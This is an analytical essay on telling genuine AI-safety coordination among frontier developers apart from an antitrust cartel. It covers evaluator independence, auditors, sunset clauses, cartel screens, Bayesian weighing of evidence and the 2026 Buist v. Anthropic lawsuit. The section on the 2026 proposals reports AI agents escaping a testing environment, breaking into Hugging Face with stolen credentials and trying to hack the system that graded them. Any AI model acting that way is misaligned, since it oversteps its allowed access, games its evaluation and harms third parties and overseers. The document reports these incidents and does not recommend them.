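Developers have promised evaluators more freedom in public than they offered in private. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two days after that report, Anthropic announced terms under which it cannot veto METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

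Payment is a separate weakness. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no cash from Anthropic, but Anthropic directly pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture earns most of its money elsewhere, but its reliance on Anthropic's products gives it a reason not to damage their reputation. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying directly because neither exists yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

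An evaluator can have financial ties to developers even when no developer pays it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account but does not remove them.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much these arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some readings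 rechecked. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the rules changed together, the experiment does not show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. Frontier developers could copy the whole arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator may miss signs of a cartel. METR's expertise is in the risks of AI, so its staff could confirm that every developer had slowed down without noticing that the developers had also agreed on subscription prices. A group that limits output needs a second check by someone who knows how cartels work and has access to the members' commercial correspondence.

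A genuine agreement may fail the outside-check test because few people are both expert and independent. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or have friends who work for one, and strict accounting rules might disqualify most of them. Two developers trying to fix a dangerous flaw within days may also have no time to appoint anyone, but they can still keep complete records for an auditor to examine later.

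### The auditor as a barrier between rivals

A neutral intermediary can let developers verify a joint limit without seeing one another's plans. For example, an auditor can check a cap on computing power and tell the developers only whether everyone has complied. A regulator can still get the full data on request. Developers don't learn when a competitor will finish its next model, so they can't respond to a rival's delay by competing less hard. This protection is weaker in small groups. If there are only two members and the auditor reports a violation, the member that complied knows the other broke the limit.

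A cartel can use an intermediary too. From 1971 to 1999, several makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber, divided the European market with the help of AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm. The firm collected the companies' sales figures, calculated which companies had deviated from the agreed shares, and kept the incriminating papers in its safe. It also reimbursed travel expenses so that the companies' accounts would show no trace of the meetings.

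AC-Treuhand did much of what an honest auditor would do, including handling confidential data and detecting cheating. But it monitored market shares rather than a safety risk, and it reported only to the cartel's members. An auditor for AI developers should have a duty to report to someone outside the group, and the developers should not be able to waive that duty.

An auditor who works with several rivals could also leak information by accident. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to Reuters, the developers have discussed stricter measures, including having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. That restriction would make leaks less likely, but no single evaluator could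 then compare the companies. Separate evaluators could instead each send a simple finding of compliance or violation to a common body. Having employees watch the evaluators seems more harmful, since staff would be less willing to speak openly.

Outsiders may also try to steal information from auditors. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Developers that share an auditor should therefore give it only the data it needs.

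### When the agreement ends

A sunset clause ends an agreement or exemption on a set date unless someone renews it. Members then have to show why it should continue, whereas without the clause customers would have to prove that it had outlived its purpose, even though the members hold most of the evidence.

From 1995, a European Union exemption let container lines share ships and coordinate timetables without risking a competition case, provided they did not fix prices. The last version covered only consortia whose members together had no more than 30 percent of the market. The European Commission renewed the exemption five times, then began another review in August 2022, after freight rates had risen sharply during the pandemic. Cargo owners wanted the exemption to end, while carriers wanted to keep it. The Commission found that few consortia still qualified, that the exemption saved carriers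 little in legal costs, and that it no longer helped small carriers compete with large ones. It let the exemption lapse on April 25, 2024.

The Commission had to prove only that there was too little reason to go on exempting the consortia, not that they had raised prices. The lapse did not prohibit joint services, but carriers now have to judge for themselves whether each one is legal. In February 2025 Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd launched a large new one. An older EU exemption, which let shipping lines fix freight rates together, had no end date. It took effect in 1987 and ended only in October 2008, after EU governments voted to repeal it.

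A sunset clause doesn't work if the agreement renews automatically. If the agreement continues for another year unless most members vote to end it, nobody has to justify keeping it, and members that profit from it have no reason to vote against it. Companies can also let an agreement expire and keep following it, because each has learned how far the others will hold back. An observer should check who decides on renewal and whether the members compete harder once the agreement ends.

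A sunset can also end a good arrangement by accident, as when the 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed for several weeks in 2025. For illustration, suppose that losing an exemption for a genuine agreement would do ten times as much harm as keeping one that protects a cartel. Without a sunset, lawmakers repeal a bad exemption 10 percent of the time. With a sunset, they let a bad one lapse 50 percent of the time, but they also fail to renew a good one 10 percent of the time. If p is the probability that the agreement is genuine, the sunset does more good than harm when

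(0.5 − 0.1) × (1 − p) > 0.1 × 10 × p,

which means when p is below about 29 percent. If a single 60-day extension gave lawmakers time to decide and reduced accidental lapses to 1 percent, the sunset would be better whenever p was below 80 percent. A sunset for a serious danger therefore needs protection against neglect.

An agreement that addresses a lasting danger is poorly suited to a fixed end date. People will not forget how to make a dangerous virus, so the DNA companies have no obvious reason to stop screening orders on a particular day. The lack of an end date is therefore weak evidence against an agreement that only sets a minimum standard, but stronger evidence against one that limits output, because the limit harms customers for as long as it lasts.

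A pause with a known end date can also weaken before that date. If members comply only because they fear retaliation, each will gain by cheating in the last month, when it is too late for the others to retaliate. Because members expect this, they have less reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start. Penalties in a contract can prevent this, but they cannot stop developers from stockpiling chips and designs to use when the pause ends.

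The alternative is to end an agreement when models or safeguards meet a safety condition:

| | Ends on a date | Ends on a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| The danger passes early | Continues needlessly | Ends |
| The danger lasts | Ends too soon unless someone renews it | Continues |
| Who can tell that it should end | Anyone | Whoever measures the danger |
| How a cartel could abuse it | Choose a distant date or renew automatically | Choose a condition that nobody can meet |
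| How a developer in a hurry could abuse it | Prepare to race on that date | Press for an early finding of safety |

Combining a safety test with a time limit avoids the main weaknesses of each. A pause could end as soon as an outside assessor finds that new safeguards withstand 99 of 100 serious attempts to break them. If that has not happened within six months, the pause would end anyway unless a regulator finds that the danger remains. The time limit should be short because AI is advancing quickly. METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently made as much progress in one year as would have taken about two years at the earlier pace. The five-year term of a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would be far too long for a limit on capabilities.

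Honest developers may be unable to name a safety condition if nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. They can still promise to study how to measure it while the agreement lasts, and to publish the results before asking for a renewal. A cartel could pay for some research to look honest, but its members would have little reason to finish it, because a clear answer might end the agreement.

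## Market evidence and how to weigh the signs together

An observer who cannot read the members' messages or send in an auditor can still examine market data. Economists have long tried to detect cartels from prices, sales and market shares alone, using statistical tests called screens. Harrington (2006), in *Behavioral Screening and the Detection of Cartels*, distinguishes structural screens from behavioral ones. Structural screens identify markets where a cartel could easily form, for instance because they have few sellers, similar products and high barriers to entry. Behavioral screens identify patterns in prices, output or market shares that suggest a cartel has already formed.

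Harrington doubts that structural screens can work well, because most markets that would suit a cartel probably don't have one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and that a screen flags 18 of those 20 along with 98 of the 980 honest markets. Then only 18 of the 116 flagged markets, about 16 percent, contain a cartel.

Frontier AI would get a mixed score on the market conditions that help cartels. It has few leading sellers and high entry costs, but it lacks slow innovation and stable demand, two other conditions listed in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). The score would be about the same before and after the developers signed an agreement, so it could not show what kind of agreement it was.

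### The price of frozen perch

The best-known behavioral screen comes from a case in which several companies conspired to rig bids for frozen fish sold to a US military supply center in Philadelphia. The scheme collapsed in 1988 after reports of an investigation. *A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005; journal version 2006) compared the weekly price of frozen perch before and after the collapse, leaving out a transition period of about ten weeks and using the price of fresh perch as a measure of cost.

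| Per pound | During the conspiracy | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Standard deviation divided by average price | 0.022 | 0.095 | +332% |
| Average cost | $0.72 | $0.77 | +7% |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0.114 | $0.173 | +52% |

The price fell moderately when the conspiracy ended but became much more variable, and changes in cost were too small to explain this. In economic theory, a cartel's prices might be unusually steady for two reasons. Members have to agree on every change, which takes effort and creates chances to cheat. They may also avoid sudden increases that would make buyers suspicious.

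Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then looked for the same pattern at 279 gas stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from 1996 to 2002. They searched for groups of neighboring stations with high, steady prices and found none. Relative to their average, prices at the most variable station varied only about one and a half times as much as those at the steadiest, whereas the perch figure had more than quadrupled. The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed a cartel. Some stations had steadier prices than others, possibly because an oil company set them centrally, and a less careful investigator could have mistaken this for collusion.

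Older screens for collusion had a poor record. In the 1970s the Justice Department set up a unit to investigate identical bids for government contracts, and in six years it found no conspiracies. The FTC monitored gasoline prices for unusual increases, but these tended to be brief or have an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline. South Korea's automated system for detecting rigged bids gave so many high scores that officials struggled to choose which cases to investigate.

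Cartels do not always keep prices steady, either. Bolotova, Connor and Miller (2008), in *The impact of collusion on price behavior*, found that prices varied less than usual during a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, but more than usual during one in citric acid. Someone looking only for steady prices, as in the perch case, would have missed the citric acid cartel.

Abrantes-Metz (2013), the screen's lead author, later defended the method in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*. She reports that Italian officials tried it on known cartels in motor fuel and baby milk and found that it would have detected both before the authorities did. She also points to LIBOR, an interest rate based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Journalists and researchers noticed in 2008 that the estimates were suspiciously low and uniform, years before the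 investigations became public. These successes show that screens can find real misconduct, but not how many honest markets they would also flag.

### What to measure in AI

The perch screen would work badly on AI. A developer may compete hard by offering better models at the same posted price for months, and that price would look as steady as a cartel's. An observer should instead track the lowest price at which any available model can do a fixed set of tasks.

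Suppose a set of office tasks costs $10 with the cheapest suitable model, and this cost has halved every year. If the leading developers agree not to train more capable models, they can still compete to offer the existing capability more cheaply, so the cost should keep falling. If it stays at $10 while computing gets cheaper, the safety agreement does not explain why.

Another explanation could be that the pause also halted research that makes models more efficient, or that customers waiting for new models overloaded the old ones. Comparing members' prices with those of developers outside the agreement would help, since a shortage of computing power should affect both. Abrantes-Metz gives a crude example: when organized crime rigged bids for concrete in New York City in the 1980s, concrete cost 70 percent more there than in other US cities.

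Five other indicators could help, although the public can't measure all of them:

| Indicator | Can the public measure it? | What might suggest a cartel | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a given capability | Mostly, but not private discounts | It stops falling although computing gets cheaper | Customers overload existing models |
| Time between releases | Yes | Delays extend to products unrelated to the danger | Progress has become harder |
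| Gap between internal and released models | No, but an embedded evaluator can | It grows although members promised to slow development | Safety testing takes longer |
| Stability of ranks | Yes for capability, partly for sales | Ranks stop changing when the agreement starts | An honest limit holds everyone to the same rate |
| Entry and funding of newcomers | Partly, since some deals stay private | Both fall while prices rise | Investors have turned away from technology in general |
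| Safety spending | No, unless an auditor checks it | It stays flat while profits rise | Safety work has become cheaper |

Reduced output, such as longer gaps between releases, is not enough to identify a cartel, because a genuine safety slowdown reduces output too. Which products the developers delay is better evidence. If the stated danger is that models could help someone make a biological weapon, the developers have a reason to delay models with advanced knowledge of biology, but no such reason to delay a cheaper translation tool.

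The gap between internal and released models means different things under different agreements. Suppose members still finish a new model every four months but now release one only every eight. An honest agreement to delay release would produce this pattern. But if members had promised to slow development, it would show that they had broken the promise. They would also be keeping their best models for themselves and could use them to stay ahead of developers outside the agreement. An evaluator could publish the size of the gap in months without describing the models.

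Stable ranks are a common sign of a cartel because members often divide the market. From 1979 to 1994, a cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, allotted Hoechst between 51 and 53 percent of the European market, and four Japanese companies split the rest in fixed proportions. The lead in AI has moved among several companies, so it would be noticeable if it suddenly stopped moving. But a genuine safety limit on percentage growth would also keep the leader in front, as in the earlier example with scores of 100 and 80.

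The entry of new firms is harder to interpret. Higher prices should attract newcomers if members only restrict output, but entry should fall if members also deny newcomers computing power or approval. A rise in start-up funding is therefore good evidence that members are not shutting out challengers, but weak evidence that they are not restricting output.

### Combining the signs

No single indicator is reliable enough, so an observer has to combine several. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. In its odds form,

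odds after seeing a sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that coordination is genuine divided by the probability that it is collusive. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if coordination is genuine than if it is collusive. A ratio above 1 is evidence that coordination is genuine, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is collusive, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Longer gaps between releases have a ratio close to 1 because nearly every slowdown produces them.

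Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, apply the rule to ordinary cartels. Their ratios measure evidence for a cartel by dividing how often a sign appears in cartels by how often it appears in competitive markets. They suppose that market shares are stable in two-thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets. The ratio is then 3.3, which raises the probability of a cartel from 25 percent to 53 percent. They also suppose that companies tell their sales staff to put price before volume in 15 percent of cartels and 0.1 percent of competitive markets. That ratio is 150, which raises the probability from 25 percent to 98 percent. Most cartels would not show this second sign, but it is strong evidence because it almost never appears in competitive markets.

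Some of the strongest signs of collusion that Kovacic and colleagues identify are less useful here. These signs help to show that companies have secretly agreed on something, but developers coordinating on safety may say so openly. One such sign is rivals exchanging production data. Developers checking a joint cap on computing power need similar data, though they can send it to an auditor instead of to one another. A joint refusal to supply a challenger would still be suspicious.

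Suppose an observer thinks the odds are 1 to 2 that an agreement is genuine, a probability of 33 percent, and then sees three signs. All the numbers are invented:

| Sign | Probability if genuine | Probability if collusive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of existing capabilities keeps falling | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| An audit finds that safety spending has risen | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Members publish more safety research | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |

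If the signs are independent within each kind of agreement, the observer can multiply the ratios to get 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15. This raises the odds from 1:2 to 7.5:1, a probability of 88 percent. The absence of a sign also changes the odds. If the audit had found no rise in spending, its ratio would have been 40/80, or 0.5, and the probability would have been only 56 percent.

But the signs are probably not independent, because companies that spend more on safety research usually publish more of it. Suppose that, when spending rises, 90 percent of genuine groups and 75 percent of collusive ones also publish more. Once the observer knows about the spending, the publications contribute a ratio of only 90/75, or 1.2, so the combined ratio falls from 15 to 7.2.

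Correlation between signs can also make them stronger evidence together than separately. Higher costs might explain a rise in prices, and weak demand might explain a fall in imports. But higher prices should normally attract imports, so Harrington treats the combination as a sign that producers have agreed to stay out of one another's home markets. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) criticizes US courts for examining such evidence piece by piece.

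A cartel that knows which signs observers look for can copy the cheap ones. Publishing safety papers costs little, so collusive groups might soon publish as often as genuine ones, which would reduce that ratio to 1. If nobody audits the spending figures, they could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Suppose that half of collusive groups then reported higher safety spending. The ratio for spending would fall from 3 to 60/50, or 1.2. The same three signs would now be worth much less:

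| Assumption, each added to the ones above | Combined ratio | Probability that the agreement is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The signs are independent | 15 | 88% |
| Publishing goes with spending | 7.2 | 78% |
| Cartels publish as often as genuine groups | 6 | 75% |
| Cartels relabel other work as safety spending | 2.4 | 55% |

Some evidence suggests that cartels adapt. Bids that are unusually close together can lead to an investigation, so a cartel may tell its members to keep their bids apart. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) studied about 400 public contracts in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura and found that very few losing bids came close to the winning one. This pattern is itself suspicious, because a competing company that regularly wins by a wide margin could ask for more money and still win. Ortner and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, since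 the gaps may instead come from a mediator helping the cartel coordinate its bids.

A badly designed screen can strengthen a cartel. Ortner and colleagues consider a regulator that investigates every sudden change in the winning price. Cartel members then have more reason to keep the price high, because a price war would expose them to penalties. An authority that investigated every sudden increase in the pace of AI releases could likewise deter a developer from breaking a collusive slowdown. Ortner and colleagues recommend tests that a company competing on its own would almost always pass, whatever its rivals did.

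### Signs a cartel cannot afford to copy

Suppose the members of an agreement expect to earn G by restricting competition and value the reduction in danger at S. A cartel does not care about the danger, so its S is zero. It will copy any sign that costs less than G if approval of the agreement depends on it. A group that also cares about safety will pay up to G + S. Only a sign that costs between G and G + S separates the two.

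If G is $500 million and S is $2 billion, a charter that costs $1 million to write and publicize does not separate a cartel from genuine safety coordination. A $50 million donation to safety research doesn't either, though it may look generous. A sign that costs $600 million does, because a cartel would lose money by giving it.

Lost revenue is therefore good evidence only if it exceeds what the members gain from the restriction. A developer that gives up $800 million in sales of a new model has sacrificed nothing if it earns $900 million more from its older ones. The timber company Weyerhaeuser similarly limited some of its own logging while a general shortage raised its profits.

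Outside vetoes and help for entrants are often better evidence because they make collusion less profitable. If an independent assessor can end a pause once the danger has passed, a cartel cannot count on extra months of high prices. If members give newcomers computing power and free use of their safety tests, the newcomers can compete for the members' customers. The more a cartel had hoped to earn, the more both measures cost it. But the help has to be substantial, since giving start-ups a few free accounts would cost no more than writing a charter.

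A charter can still count as some evidence if breaking it would hurt the developer. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that bring the sender a loss if it fails to keep its word, and counts public commitments among them. A developer that breaks a clear public promise may lose customers or staff. But a cartel can keep every promise in a charter that does not mention prices or challengers. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to firm assurances of good conduct.

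Developers could also deposit money and get it back as they comply. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested four kinds of costly signal in experiments. All four could make a sender more credible when the cost was high, but only signals with reducible costs worked when it was low. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to. Cartels in the early 1900s often required members to pay deposits that they would lose if they cheated. A deposit that developers lose for breaking a pause would likewise show that they intend to keep the pause, whatever their reason. It would be evidence of a safety purpose only if an outsider held the money and would keep it if the developers shut out a challenger.

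Honest developers may also refuse to give burdensome signs of good faith. A small company may be unable to afford them, and a developer may reasonably fear that an assessor with a veto would make a bad decision. Suppose 40 percent of genuine groups and 5 percent of cartels accept an outside veto. Accepting one has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the group being genuine. Refusing one has a ratio of 60/95, or about 0.63, which is only weak evidence that the group is a cartel.

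### How sure an observer needs to be

The earlier threshold for clearing an agreement, stated as the odds that it is genuine, is C/D, where C is the harm from clearing a cartel and D is the harm from blocking a genuine agreement. If D is ten times C, the threshold is 1 to 10, so the observer who began at 1 to 2 would clear the agreement without seeing any signs.

Suppose the agreement would reduce the danger only slightly, so that C is four times D. The observer then needs odds of at least 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent, to clear the agreement. If the three signs are independent, the probability is 88 percent and the observer should clear it. If publishing and spending tend to occur together, the probability falls to 78 percent, which is too low. Nobody has seen enough AI agreements to estimate such ratios well, so an observer should try several plausible values and check whether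 the decision changes.

When it does, an investigation may be better than an immediate decision. At 78 percent, the expected harm is about 0.87D from clearing the agreement and 0.78D from blocking it. An investigation that could settle the question at a cost of 0.1D, including any harm from the delay, would be better than either decision. Abrantes-Metz compares a cartel screen to a medical scan that finds a lump, after which a doctor orders a biopsy. If the price of existing capabilities stops falling soon after developers agree to slow down, a regulator could ask for their internal discussions of prices. An honest group should be able to show that each member still set its own prices.

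## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development together

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted within a week that its agents were responsible. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026), Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open web and acted unlawfully.

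Over the next five months, leading developers slowed some of their own work, asked the government for rules and for protection from antitrust law, and talked to one another about safety. Only an agreement that resulted from those talks could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The public record shows much more clearly what each company did alone than what any of them agreed to.

### Amodei's essay

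Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

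If that fear is even roughly right, an observer can clear an agreement without being very sure that it is genuine. Suppose the loss would be $300 billion, and a slowdown would cost customers $3 billion in delayed improvements. If the slowdown cut the chance of the loss by 5 percentage points, a genuine agreement would be worth $15 billion minus $3 billion, or $12 billion. By the earlier rule, clearing it is better if the probability that it is genuine exceeds 3/(3 + 12), or 20 percent. If the slowdown cut the chance by only 2 points, the threshold would be 50 percent. At 1 point, even a genuine agreement would only break even. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of research could "greatly reduce" the risk. He adds that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then.

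Amodei's plan combines unilateral and joint restraint. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators. Amodei wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", though he conceded that some of this would be legally difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Developers would keep training models but would take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that it is.

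Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate the discussions among developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Read literally, such a waiver would protect rivals discussing a limit on progress but not carrying it out.

Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the US lead in AI. A safety advocate would see this as the purpose of coordinating, but a market leader would want the same thing from a cartel. A limit on the rate of progress keeps the leader in front, as the earlier example of developers with scores of 100 and 80 showed. The word "unchecked" may reduce this concern, because it suggests that a challenger could go faster if outsiders had checked its safeguards. Any agreement would have to include that exception, and challengers would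 have to be able to use it in practice.

### What the rivals and the government answered

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to Huamani. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. He added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or a law before starting work. Stan dates that remark to September 14. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

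The cooperation therefore began before Amodei's essay, but it was not necessarily an agreement to slow down. Altman spoke of beginning "the work of providing this confidence", which the three developers could do by comparing test methods or reporting accidents to one another. Antitrust law mostly allows both. They could also have discussed how fast each should train its next model, and Lehane's confirmation is consistent with either possibility.

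*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, an analysis written by ChatGPT-5.6 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could be illegal. It also says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote several days before Amodei's essay that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily until they had common safety thresholds. This was not a promise, but rivals who read it would learn that OpenAI might slow down if they did.

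Officials in Washington were mostly hostile to the proposals. On September 15 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, Godoy notes. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why industry leaders wanted regulation that, if strong, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

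Trump and Ferguson gave opposite accounts of what the companies stood to gain. Asking for strong rules is a sign of sincerity if the rules would bankrupt the developers, but not if they would protect the developers from challengers. Each account could be true of a different rule, which is a reason to judge a proposal by its text and not by the fact that a company wants regulation.

Europe's top antitrust enforcer raised a different objection on September 17, arguing that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to the headline of Law360's report. Amodei partly agrees, since Anthropic's strategy has been to make safety something companies compete on. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Such competition can improve safeguards that employees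 or customers notice. It does less to protect third parties, or to restrain a developer that thinks it will lose the race if it stops to test.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reported on September 25 that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", unlike even China's leader, Xi Jinping. Four days later, major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei credits the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that Amodei's call and his rivals' endorsements let the largest laboratories present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, whose costs they can absorb more easily than smaller competitors can. The companies at least made the accord openly and with the government present, though that is no defense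 under antitrust law.

The industry's request for protection also seems to have been wider than Amodei's essay suggested. According to Law360, AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In October, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". A waiver for safety conversations and an exemption for a slowdown carry very different risks to customers, and a company that publicly asks for one while privately seeking the other invites suspicion. But the requests may have come from different companies, or lawyers may have concluded that a waiver for conversations would be of little use. The companies could settle the question by publishing the texts they sent to Congress.

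### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

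The complaint treats Amodei's essay as Anthropic's offer of a joint slowdown and the replies from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google as the acceptance. Stan quotes the complaint's claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report, with no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses.

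The plaintiffs rely most on the request for a waiver. They point out that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They argue that asking whether coordination was lawful showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without an answer showed intent.

A public request for permission to cooperate is weak evidence of a cartel. A careful company asks its lawyers and the government before it cooperates with rivals, whereas the peroxide makers who hired AC-Treuhand hid their papers in a safe. A public request is therefore more likely to come from a group that believes it has a good reason to cooperate. It does not help the companies much in court, though, because if they did agree to restrict output and the court applies the per se rule, their reason will not count.

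The case depends first on whether the developers agreed to anything. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, and they can point to more than similar behavior. One rival proposed joint limits, three others approved, and an executive confirmed that some of them were already working together. The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began months before September (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). Hetzscholdt's analysis describes it as an alleged working group that had existed since July. If that group discussed the pace of development, the essay would look more like publicity for an existing plan than an offer.

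The defendants have several good answers. The public statements contained no rate, date or technical limit, so it is unclear what Altman, Musk and Hassabis would have been agreeing to. An agreement can violate antitrust law without being as precise as a contract, but rivals who restrict output usually need to know by how much. The airlines that allegedly coordinated fares sent one another exact prices and dates. Lawfare warns that courts might condemn a pause that works like "a detailed agreement among direct competitors", but the executives' statements in September were not detailed.

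Amodei also wrote that some of the coordination would need government support, and a proposal to do something once the government allows it is not an agreement to do it now. This defense is weaker for OpenAI, because Altman said the work could begin without an exemption, though his remark doesn't specify what the work was. There is even less evidence against SpaceXAI, since Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners. Musk may only have agreed publicly that a competitor was right about a danger.

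Damages are probably the plaintiffs' greatest difficulty, as Hetzscholdt's analysis also concludes. A subscriber who pays $20 a month paid about $4 between the essay and the lawsuit. If the alleged pact made the service worth 5 percent less from the first day, that subscriber lost 20 cents. With 10 million subscribers, the total would be $2 million, or $6 million after tripling. If the slowdown lasted a year, each subscriber would lose $12, and the tripled total would be $360 million. But to prove any loss, the plaintiffs must show how good the models would have been without the pact, and the defendants can point to strong models that appeared soon after it supposedly began. An injunction is easier to justify because it requires showing only a threat of harm.

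The plaintiffs are more likely to obtain the companies' messages than to win large damages. Those messages would be far more informative than the public statements. Notes on how to test whether agents can escape a sandbox would support the companies, while a table of planned training runs or a request that a rival delay a release would support the plaintiffs.

Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also appeals to safety. He told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements". A court applying *Professional Engineers* should give that argument no more weight than the companies' own warnings. But Rowley objects to the companies making these decisions, and many people who want slower development share that objection.

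### Rules made by the government

Most of the critics who took the danger seriously wanted the government to set the limits. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups called the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential". They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They described the companies' voluntary promises of transparency as progress that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

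A week later, 26 state and territorial attorneys general made similar demands in a letter to Congress. Letitia James of New York led the group, and the letter was addressed to the leaders of both parties in both houses, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). The attorneys general wanted development to proceed at "an intentional pace", as the Illinois Attorney General put it, with federal oversight of safety testing. They also wanted the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings, and experienced people to make the critical safety decisions without having to maximize profits.

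The attorneys general did not oppose slower development, and they asked Congress for an intentional pace. Their letter could help the developers show that market leaders did not invent the concern about speed. But the attorneys general could still sue the developers for privately agreeing on a pace.

Hanley and Rao, who called the exemption request a ruse, likewise reject letting developers control the pace of development through their own agreement. A law would also bind companies that would not have joined such an agreement, though it would not necessarily be fairer to challengers.

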